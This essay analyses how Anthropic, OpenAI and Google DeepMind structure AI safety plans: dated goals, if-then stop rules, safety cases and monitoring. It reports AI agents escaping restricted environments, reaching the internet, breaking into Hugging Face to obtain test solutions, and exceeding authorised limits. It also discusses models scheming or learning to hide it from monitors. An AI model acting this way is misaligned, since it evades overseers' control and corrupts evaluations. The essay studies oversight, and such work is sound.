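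The early warning levels in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework worked as capability deadlines. Anthropic hoped that other developers would publish roadmaps like its own, as did Williams and Freund in an article they last updated in March 2026. Their hope suggests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no direct equivalent at the time, but any of them may have set dated safety goals since then or have them under another name.

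### Who grades the goals

Anthropic sets its own goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what to redact from the public version. Williams and Freund compare this to a student "grading its own homework". The company's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, must discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals it missed. But outsiders have to review those reports only in limited cases, and the yearly check of procedures would not establish whether the alignment tests were thorough.

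The public pages do not name an owner for any goal, either in the summaries of current goals or in the full text of closed ones. This is a serious omission because, as Anthropic points out, the goals need people from many departments with different managers. Anthropic gives its full-time employees a fuller version of the roadmap, so they may know who is responsible, but outsiders who want to know why the alignment tests fell short can only ask the company as a whole.

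### Whether goals that Anthropic can revise still have force

Anthropic calls the roadmap a "forcing function", something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. Safety work often needs help from teams with other priorities, and it can conflict with the company's immediate commercial interests. If the company has publicly announced a goal and a date, a security engineer can point to them when another team says it is too busy. That team also has a reason to help, because a missed goal would be an embarrassing entry in the log.

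As evidence, Anthropic cites the protections it introduced in May 2025 against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It says its earlier policy pushed it to develop better classifiers for this purpose. But that policy also implied that Anthropic would pause if its protections were not ready. The roadmap includes no such penalty, so the earlier success does not show that a public goal is enough. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice. If its staff thought so too, the threat of a pause may not have motivated them.

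Critics object that goals do not bind a company that can change them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and notes that the roadmap is fully subject to change. Anthropic has promised only to try not to weaken a goal simply because the company cannot meet it.

That promise is hard to check against the record. Anthropic said it delayed the secure research environment to put a more valuable security goal first. This may be true, and the company did at least move the staff to other safety work. But any company without enough staff for two projects can describe delaying one as prioritising the other. Anthropic did not explain why its testing for the alignment goal had been less extensive than planned, so readers can't tell whether it changed its mind or ran out of time.

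The same secure research environment is also the best evidence that the dates had some effect. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were practical and could easily have dropped the project, but it kept a deadline for the first phase. By October it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. The public goal may have kept the project going long enough for Anthropic to overcome its doubts. But AI models had also broken into outside companies' systems during tests that year, which gave every developer a new reason to isolate its models and could also explain the change.

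Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the roadmap's goals. This would make the dates more credible without requiring the company to predict which projects will succeed. Anthropic could still abandon a disappointing project, but it would have to move the staff or money to another one. It would also find it harder to blame a late goal on a shortage of staff.

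The goals due on 1 January 2027 will test the roadmap better than most of the goals Anthropic has closed. Keeping comprehensive records of AI development requires many teams to cooperate, and the deadline falls just as the company hopes to begin training its next model. If the records are not ready, Anthropic will have to either start training without them or extend a delay it has already called costly.

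## Branches that say what evidence would change the plan

Anthropic could decide now what it will do if its records of AI development are late. Such a rule would be a branch. A complete branch consists of an observation, a threshold, someone to measure it, an action, a deadline for acting and a condition for resuming.

### One branch, taken apart

The invented company with the head of alignment could write this rule for its training runs:

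> Our monitors will watch every training run for attempts by the model to reach the internet or switch off its monitoring. A reviewer who does not work on the run will check each alert within one hour. If the reviewer confirms even one attempt, the head of alignment will stop the run within the next hour and withdraw the model from all internal use. The run may restart once engineers have closed the route the model used and outside testers have searched for two weeks without finding another.

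| Part | In the example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | An attempt to reach the internet or switch off monitoring | Staff argue over what counts as "worrying behaviour" while the run continues |
| Threshold | One confirmed attempt | Staff excuse each attempt as an isolated case |
| Measurer | A reviewer who does not work on the run | The engineers who would lose their run decide whether the alert is genuine |
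| Action | Stop the run and withdraw the model | The company opens an inquiry and carries on training |
| Deadline | One hour to check, one more to stop | The run finishes before anyone acts |
| Condition for resuming | Route closed, and two weeks of failed attempts by outside testers | The run restarts as soon as waiting becomes too expensive |

The reviewer also protects the company from false alarms. If the model attempts 100,000 tasks a day during training and the monitors wrongly flag one in 10,000, they will raise ten false alerts a day. A company that stopped for every alert would never finish a run, and its staff would soon ignore the rule.

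If a plan doesn't say under what conditions work can resume, people may also be slower to stop. Managers who can't tell whether a stop will last two days or two months have a strong reason to call an alert a false alarm.

### Hobbhahn's two requests

Hobbhahn doubted that AI companies could build a good enough safety culture within a few years, so he picked out the part he thought most important. A company's leaders should agree on what evidence would make them pause development, and they should "actively seek that evidence". For example, leaders who promise to pause if a test shows sabotage will never have to pause if nobody runs the test. He wanted the agreement early because he thought the outcome of AI might depend on a few decisions that people make quickly and under pressure.

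He also asked companies to prepare their responses to signs of scheming, but did not specify which evidence should lead them to do nothing, retrain the model or discard it. A company could reasonably do nothing if its testers had told the model to scheme, but discard the model if it had schemed unprompted to protect its own aims.

Retraining is the hardest response to write a rule for because, as Hobbhahn pointed out, punishing a model for scheming may make it scheme less or only teach it to hide its scheming. Suppose a model schemes in 20 of 1,000 tests and, after retraining, in none of the next 1,000. It may have changed, or it may have learned to recognise the tests. The condition for resuming should therefore require tests that the company did not use in the retraining, and preferably some evidence from the model's internal activity.

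Even if a model never schemes in 1,000 trials of a fair test, its true rate of scheming could be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day for a company would scheme about 3,000 times a day.

### Anthropic's if-then rules before 2026

Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around branches, which it called if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company also promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it had to pause if those safeguards weren't ready.

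In May 2025, Anthropic introduced protections against chemical and biological weapons as part of a set of safeguards called ASL-3. The company applied these safeguards even when it could not tell whether a model had definitely passed a threshold. Writing a threshold this way is sensible when measurements are poor, because the company has to act unless it can rule out the danger.

The changelog of the Anthropic policy shows that the branches had already loosened before version 3:

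- In October 2024, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own stopped triggering stronger safeguards automatically. It would now trigger more testing and faster preparation.
- In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.
- In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It activated ASL-3 the same month.

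Anthropic explained each change. It argued in May that the main danger was large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft by an employee. This is plausible, but when a company rewrites a required action just before it comes due, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has improved the rule or made it more convenient.

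Anthropic had also left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, intending to define them as it learned more, so its branches were vaguest for the most dangerous models.

### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these rules, partly because it found its thresholds ambiguous. It also said it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but that its own uncertainty had weakened the public case and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for the higher levels, such as SL5 security, which RAND thought would probably require help from the national security community.

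The company considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that would let it comply easily, but rejected this because it would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Openly dropping a promise is more honest than keeping it in name only, though in both cases the company no longer has to stop.

Anthropic's plans for itself differ greatly from its recommendations for the whole industry at the threshold for automated AI R&D. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, that its own staff could not misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic expects this to require security at roughly SL4. In its own plans, Anthropic lists projects to complete and reports to publish, and says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

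Apart from the promises to delay that depend on competitors, the policy's branches mostly require written reviews or analyses. If a Risk Report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must examine a fuller version. Anthropic asks for the reviewer's public comments within 30 days. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated R&D than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These rules have clear triggers and deadlines, but Anthropic can keep training and using the model while the reviews and analyses are being written.

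### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz argues that, for outsiders, the main purpose of the safety levels was to make Anthropic either do what it had agreed to do, even if that became expensive, or admit that it had not. A promise to make a "strong argument" gives the company much more freedom: "They promise make a good argument. They decide what is a good argument." He thinks a company can always convince itself if the decision matters enough to it.

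He accepts that nobody yet knows where all the red lines should be, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company cannot name any. He found no test in version 3.0 that a model must pass before release. He also worried that Anthropic no longer had to maintain its practical ability to pause. That ability takes preparation, because a company that has promised customers a new model by June, or needs the income from it to pay for chips, may be unable to follow its own rule.

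Mowshowitz also objected to the gap between present models and the automated R&D threshold, which version 3.0 set at a doubling of the speed of progress. He asked two AI models how much Claude Opus 4.6 would have sped up progress, and got estimates of about 9% from Opus itself and about 30% from GPT-5.4 Pro. He suspected that the true figure was higher, and such estimates are weak evidence. But his request for an intermediate threshold does not depend on them, because a company could go from a 30% speed-up to 90% without reaching a threshold that required a response. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier thresholds might be sensible but had not added one as of July.

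In one respect, the new policy differs less from the old one than Mowshowitz suggests, because Anthropic already judged some of its own arguments under the earlier rules. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 2025 requirement for "an affirmative case" that identified the risks from misaligned models and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. The more important change is that before 2026 Anthropic would have had to stop if its argument failed, and now it has to stop only in certain competitive situations.

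### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI kept a stop rule in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The framework covers three kinds of ability that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for each. In the table, a "zero-day" is a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

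| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
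| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI R&D |

When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have strong security during development and must not release the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against a misaligned model before using the model widely inside the company. For self-improvement, the table of required safeguards lists only security.

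If a model crosses the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed the threshold. This instruction to stop is much clearer than anything Anthropic has for its own models in version 3.

The weakest part is the condition for resuming. Read literally, it requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, not to put them in place. OpenAI presumably meant to do both, because elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. But OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so it would write the test for restarting when it was already close to having to stop. The rule also has no deadline for halting.

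One of the measures for self-improvement could trigger the halt too late. OpenAI would count AI R&D as fully automated if models improved by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and could sustain that pace for several months. If the company waited three months to confirm the pace, its models would have advanced about three generations by the time it stopped. The alternative measure, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could trigger the halt earlier, but people may disagree about when an agent fits that description.

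### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a restricted environment during a cybersecurity test. They used an unknown flaw to reach the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained solutions to the test. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that year. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) distinguishes the two cases because someone had accidentally given Anthropic's models internet access, and they had not escaped.

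Both developers stopped some of their work over the following months. In the table, "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards for success.

| Action | Did a rule written beforehand require it? | Published condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause of some RL training, announced in August, and its hold on a larger run | Not clearly | Partial: move work to upgraded environments |
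| OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra as Critical, 1 September | Yes, a halt unless it had specified Critical safeguards | Yes, but OpenAI sets the standard |
| OpenAI's 11-day halt, September | Partly | Vague: confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Only a general rule about adequate safeguards | Vague: meet its safety standards |
| Anthropic's halts after its July disclosure | No specific rule in its scaling policy | Unclear |

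OpenAI described its August pause as a choice. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, the company wrote that its standards had to stay ahead of the growing risks and that it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet them. While it strengthened and tested its research systems, it paused reinforcement learning (RL) training of the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold until 28 August.

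Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other workloads would stay paused until OpenAI had moved them to upgraded environments. Only people inside the company could check whether it had done so, and the move alone would not show that the new environments were secure enough.

The Critical rule was relevant by then, because OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out Astra reaching that level in cybersecurity. The company was rewriting the framework that month. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing the model with the most dangerous cyber abilities restricted.

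That sequence fits the framework if OpenAI had already specified and introduced Critical safeguards. The company had strengthened its controls, but it is unclear whether it finished the revised framework before the designation, as it had expected to in 2025. OpenAI (2026) had confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks. The older rule therefore still applied, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met it.

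The September halt had the clearest trigger. On 20 September a model in training escaped its isolated environment through a fault in OpenAI's setup of DNS, the internet's address system. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

OpenAI had written part of the response beforehand. Under its August arrangements, staff who learned of a likely breach of a critical security boundary were expected to pause the affected activity, which covered the run in which the breach occurred. OpenAI decided on the much wider halt at the time, and this was more cautious than the rule required. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*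 confirms that training resumed on 1 October. That condition depends on OpenAI's own judgment, and a company under commercial pressure can become confident too early.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the model as one the company held back because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. The decision would be a much more useful precedent if OpenAI published how often the model exceeded its limits and how rarely a successor must do so before release.

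Anthropic disclosed in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Its scaling policy had no threshold for hacking. Mowshowitz noted in his review of version 3.0 of the policy that Anthropic had removed cyber operations from its list of dangers, although OpenAI and Google still tested for them. The halts therefore came under Anthropic's general statement that it would consider pausing in cases its commitments did not cover.

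According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said it had decided on its later six-week training delay independently of any safety incidents. A planned delay can be useful, but because no particular evidence triggered this one, it doesn't help anyone predict when Anthropic would delay again.

A developer could fairly reply that discretion worked. Both companies stopped work without a detailed rule that required it, and OpenAI went further in September than its rule required. Nobody had predicted that agents would break into Hugging Face during a test, and a company that waited for an exact match with its written rules might have continued.

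But a branch does not have to predict the details of an incident. A rule covering any unauthorised access to an outside system would have applied to the incidents at both companies. A written threshold would also show which incidents the company considers serious enough to stop for. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in a November lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI publicly announced only a few pauses that year. If the allegation is right, the company must have judged most of the incidents too minor for a general halt, and the public has no rule to check those judgements against.

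### Safety cases before further training

On 28 September, during its 11-day halt, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

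Under most branches, training continues until someone finds a problem, but the safety case proposal would stop it until someone had shown that it was safe to continue. This helps with dangers that nobody has thought to look for, as long as the people who judge the safety case are willing to reject it.

OpenAI called safety cases a "north star" because it doubted anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. New abilities appear as models grow, so an argument that holds for one model may fail for the next. The company was still writing a framework to turn its guidelines into standard practice. OpenAI restarted training three days after the proposal, and it is unclear whether the restarted runs already had such documentation.

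By 18 November OpenAI had decided to train frontier models with no live internet access. It had also introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it moved from internal use to release. These reviews are branches that occur at fixed points, so they are harder to forget than a rule that depends on someone noticing a problem. But the company wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its conclusions, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the team responsible for the model has to approve every case.

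OpenAI's most precise new rule is that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When someone orders a stop, a system called the Control Room can end a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI built it into the computers that run the models, so research projects don't each have to install their own off switch.

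Stopping quickly matters less if detection is slow. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Up to 18 minutes could therefore pass before anyone could order a stop that takes 35 seconds. An automatic stop would avoid the wait for a person, but the alert could still take up to 15 minutes.

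OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what that incident looked like. The September breach was a better test because the model used a new route. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, which gives some idea of how much computing it takes to look for the evidence that Hobbhahn wanted leaders to seek.

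Automatic stops suit events that a computer can recognise, such as an outside connection. Signs of scheming usually need interpretation. In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its models and internal records, partly to help with this. One of them is Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will examine:

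- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim could serve as the observation in a branch. For instance, OpenAI could commit to retraining from an earlier version of the model if Apollo found that training had rewarded subversion. The announced terms cover what Apollo may publish and what OpenAI may redact. They give the public a way to learn that a claim has failed, but OpenAI would still have to decide how to respond.

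Hours after Amodei outlined his proposals for legislation on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed a branch for the whole industry. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models exceeded each set capability limit. At the first limit, it would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

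OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout training with little computation, so they could tell when a model was approaching a limit.

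Perplexity is a poor measure of danger by itself. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that developers' figures are hard to compare and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could have the same perplexity even though one had since learned to plan and carry out long attacks. OpenAI therefore wants to combine perplexity with other tests. It published its own models' figures to help establish a common measure, but it had calculated them with internal code, and outsiders could not verify them. It also did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

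## How the developers' 2025 documents measured up

In 2025, AI developers explained their approach to safety mainly in safety frameworks and research statements. On the five criteria, the frameworks did best on branches and the research statements did best on assumptions. Neither included much about resources. The developers tied most of their safety work to levels of AI capability rather than to dates.

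### Google DeepMind's assumptions

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published the most thorough research statement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes in more than 100 pages how the company hopes to stop AI from seriously harming humanity. The paper filled a gap that DeepMind's own researchers had acknowledged. In 2024 they wrote that their main lines of research "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk", according to a July 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies.

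The authors state five assumptions, give evidence for each and explain how each one affects their work.

| Assumption | Some of the evidence | Effect on Google's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep building AI with today's methods | The methods have a strong record, their inputs can plausibly keep growing until about 2030, and no rival looks as promising | Work on protections that fit today's methods |
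| AI will not stop improving at the human level | The best chess program's rating is 3643 and the highest human rating ever is 2882, so the program should win about 98.8% of the time | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
| Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Forecasts vary widely and past ones were often wrong | Prefer protections that engineers can introduce at short notice |
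| AI that does research could make progress accelerate | Some economic models and studies of software research allow it | Let AI do more of the safety research too |
| Abilities grow fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort grow | Large jumps across many abilities at once are rare | Test protections on each generation and prepare for the next few |

"Very capable" means at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, pointed out to co-author Samuel Albanie that anyone who learns ten words of a rare language is better at it than 99% of people. Albanie replied that the comparison covers only people who have the skill, such as those who can already juggle three balls (Filan, 2025, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*).

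The paper supports the acceleration assumption with a growth model, which assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. The efficiency of the AI's software, *A*, grows at a percentage rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β), where λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Each improvement speeds up the next if λ is greater than β, and progress slows down if λ is smaller.

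Economists have tried to estimate λ ÷ β from past software research. For computer chess, which has the best data, they got 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so progress looks more likely to slow down but could still speed up. In four other fields the typical estimate was above 1, though not by a statistically significant amount. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway progress is plausible. They add that the model overestimates progress because it leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it because it holds the number of chips fixed.

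As Filan noticed, acceleration makes the assumption of smooth progress less reassuring. Google expects AI's abilities to grow smoothly relative to computing power and research effort, but not relative to calendar time. If automated researchers multiplied research effort tenfold within a month, AI could improve exactly as Google expects and still leave people only weeks to test each generation. Google proposes using AI to speed up safety research as well. If AI turns out to help capabilities research much more than safety research, Google says developers may need to invest more in using AI for safety. It leaves how to do that for later, although Hobbhahn wanted a plan for a situation close to this one.

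Google's paper is clearer about what would happen if today's methods stopped producing better AI or were replaced by a new method. In the first case, much of the research would become less relevant, but the danger would shrink too. In the second, Google would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. Albanie told Filan that writing the section had made him ask what evidence the team had and when it would need to throw away some of its work. Bensinger had predicted this benefit in 2022.

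Google's paper leaves out other assumptions. It discusses where the risk comes from but not how large it is, and it sets no threshold for "severe harm", saying that society should set it. It also excludes competition from its scope, though it acknowledges that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless rival races ahead. A reader therefore can't tell how far ahead of its rivals Google thought it was or how long it would be willing to wait.

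### What Google left for later

Shah and colleagues sort the dangers of AI into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a person tells an AI to cause harm, for example by attacking a power grid.
- **Misalignment:** an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** an AI causes harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that needs repair.
- **Structural risks:** many people, organisations and AI systems cause harm together, and no single one of them is at fault.

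Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" covers only misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind expects ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and it thinks structural risks often need new norms or institutions that one company can't create. The paper also leaves out governance, which it describes as "equally if not more important" than the technical work.

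The authors also postpone some dangers within misalignment, including the new risks of superintelligence and AI that edits its own weights, because they expect smooth progress to give them enough warning. Another is goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it reasons and forms new concepts. In early 2025 they thought models were too poor at learning new skills while working for this to be an urgent problem, but wrote that it was important to keep monitoring this ability. That is the start of a branch in the plan, but they did not say how good a model would have to become, who would decide, or what Google would do next.

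Postponing superintelligence also makes the plan depend on the AI that comes before it. The hope is that each aligned generation of AI will help align the next, which the paper calls bootstrapping. This works only if Google succeeds in training models to have the right aims. Google's planned backup restrictions might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they would not make it try its best at research, and people might not notice if it sabotaged work that is hard to check. The paper acknowledges this problem but offers no alternative to bootstrapping in case training fails and only the restrictions hold.

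### Dates, owners, resources and branches

Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" uses 2030 as a planning horizon, but its summary and conclusion set no deadlines for the company's own work. Deadlines may matter less for what the paper calls an "anytime" approach, made up of protections that engineers can introduce quickly when needed, but only if researchers have already developed those protections. The paper describes many of its techniques as "nascent" and says that interpretability can't yet reliably catch a misaligned model that behaves well in tests. A deadline would show whether Google expects these techniques to be ready by 2030.

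The paper has 30 authors, but its summary doesn't put any of them in charge of a particular problem. Google's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* by Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), carries the names of four senior people who stood behind the approach, but it doesn't identify who had to carry it out. The paper also calls for investment in several research areas, but its summary gives no amounts of money, staff or computing power. A figure might appear in a technical chapter, but critics could hardly hold the company to a commitment that it had left out of the summary.

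The paper's plan for how Google would respond to different findings is more developed for misuse than for misalignment. If tests show that a model has dangerous abilities, Google adds protections under its Frontier Safety Framework and then tries to break them. For misalignment, the paper proposes safety cases. Google would first argue that a model is too weak to cause severe harm and, once that was no longer true, that its monitoring and restrictions would stop a misaligned model. The paper warns that the first argument may soon fail and that both will probably be insufficient for highly capable AI. Its discussion of safety cases does not specify whether Google would stop if it had no convincing argument left.

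### Whether it is fair to grade a research agenda

One could object that Google's paper never claims to be a plan. It describes itself as a "research agenda" and "a roadmap rather than a solution", and Google (2025) introduced it as a starting point for conversations with the industry. Researchers usually can't commit their company's money or promise to stop its training runs, and tying every idea in an agenda to a deadline might discourage them from following unexpected results.

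But they also referred to "the plans that we outline in this document", and Albanie described Google's work to Filan as fitting new developments into a cohesive plan. He added that the team would very probably replan before 2030. Readers also had little else to judge, because the Frontier Safety Framework dealt mainly with misuse and had only a short section on deceptive models.

It is therefore fair to say that the paper includes no owners, budget or deadlines for the research, but unfair to blame the researchers who wrote it. Google's leadership could have published a short companion document that assigned the research to teams and committed the necessary computing power. Without one, outsiders could see what the safety team wanted to do but not whether the company would fund it.

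### OpenAI's principles

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is only about 3,000 words long. The company expected AGI to start transforming the world "within a few years". It had once imagined AGI as a sudden leap, which is why it initially held back GPT-2. By 2025 it saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that releasing each one helps people learn how to make the next one safe.

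OpenAI and Google both assumed smooth progress, but OpenAI did not discuss how acceleration could leave people too little time to learn from each system. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's statement strong if one accepts its assumptions, but he strongly disagreed with several of them. He could evaluate the assumptions separately from the rest of the statement because OpenAI had written them down.

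The rest of the statement is mostly principles, such as using several layers of defence and looking for safety methods that improve as models do. OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to improve alignment by using computing power, but did not say how much it would use or mention its earlier pledge of 20%. Another principle is that safety is a "collective effort" in which companies, governments and researchers should cooperate. This is sensible, but OpenAI did not assign its own share of the work to anyone.

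OpenAI also considered what to do if a model's risks became unacceptable. It might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release a tool that the model had made instead of the model itself. The last option would let a company share a new medicine, for instance, without sharing the AI that designed it. But OpenAI did not say what level of risk would be unacceptable or which response it would choose. It left hard trade-offs to the Preparedness Framework, which required it to halt development of Critical models.

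### Anthropic's policy and Bowman's essay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 came closer to a plan than the other frameworks. It included a responsible officer, if-then rules and, unusually, a figure for resources. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to need 5–10% of its employees in security and related jobs. The figure was an expectation, and "related jobs" could cover many people, but an auditor could at least have compared it with the staff list.

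Anthropic's policy included an exception under which it might lower its own requirements if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without similar protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google and OpenAI had comparable exceptions by October 2025.

The policy said little about how Anthropic would align a model in the first place. Sam Bowman, one of the company's alignment researchers, addressed this in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. He thought AI that could automate much of AI research might plausibly be a couple of years away, and that researchers were unlikely to understand alignment well enough by then. Developers should therefore concentrate on catching and fixing misaligned models:

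1. Train the model with the best available methods.
2. Audit it several times during training, using many different techniques.
3. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, look for the cause.
4. Go back to an earlier stage of training, fix the cause and try again.
5. Repeat until the audits find nothing, or change plans if the attempts keep failing in the same way.
6. Keep monitoring the model after release, and return to the search for causes if new signs appear.

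This is a branching plan, but Bowman did not say how many failures should make a company change course. The number matters because repeated attempts can select for misaligned models that the audits miss. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, and the audits catch 95% of those and never reject an aligned one. For every 1,000 attempts, 500 aligned models and 25 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passed would have about a 5% chance of being misaligned. If 90% of attempts produced a misaligned model, 100 aligned models and 45 misaligned ones would pass, and the chance would be about 31%.

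The company can't observe directly how often its training goes wrong, but it can get some idea from the number of failures. In the easier case it would need about two attempts on average before a model passed, and in the harder case about seven. A company on its seventh attempt should therefore trust a clean audit much less than a company on its second. It could decide beforehand to stop after four failures and have outsiders examine its methods. Bowman recognised the general problem. He thought a company with all the audits he listed might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, but that one with only two or three could be in trouble after a handful of repetitions.

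His standard for a warning sign also depends on the circumstances. An audit result should lead to action if well-informed experts think the model is less aligned than expected or might be severely misaligned. But he thought it prudent to investigate more risks when other developers aren't taking much greater risks themselves. If the company were racing reckless rivals, it might therefore ignore a result it would otherwise investigate.

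Bowman wrote that Anthropic was committed to "investing seriously" in these measures and was hiring for several teams, two of them new. He gave no budget or deadline. In a separate 2025 essay quoted by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. An outsider couldn't judge whether Anthropic had met this goal without knowing which problems count and how often a method must succeed to be reliable.

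### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI published frameworks but no research statement comparable to Google's. The Future of Life Institute describes Meta's Frontier AI Framework as voluntary commitments to test for dangerous abilities, strengthen protections when a model crosses a threshold, and pause development or release if the protections are inadequate.

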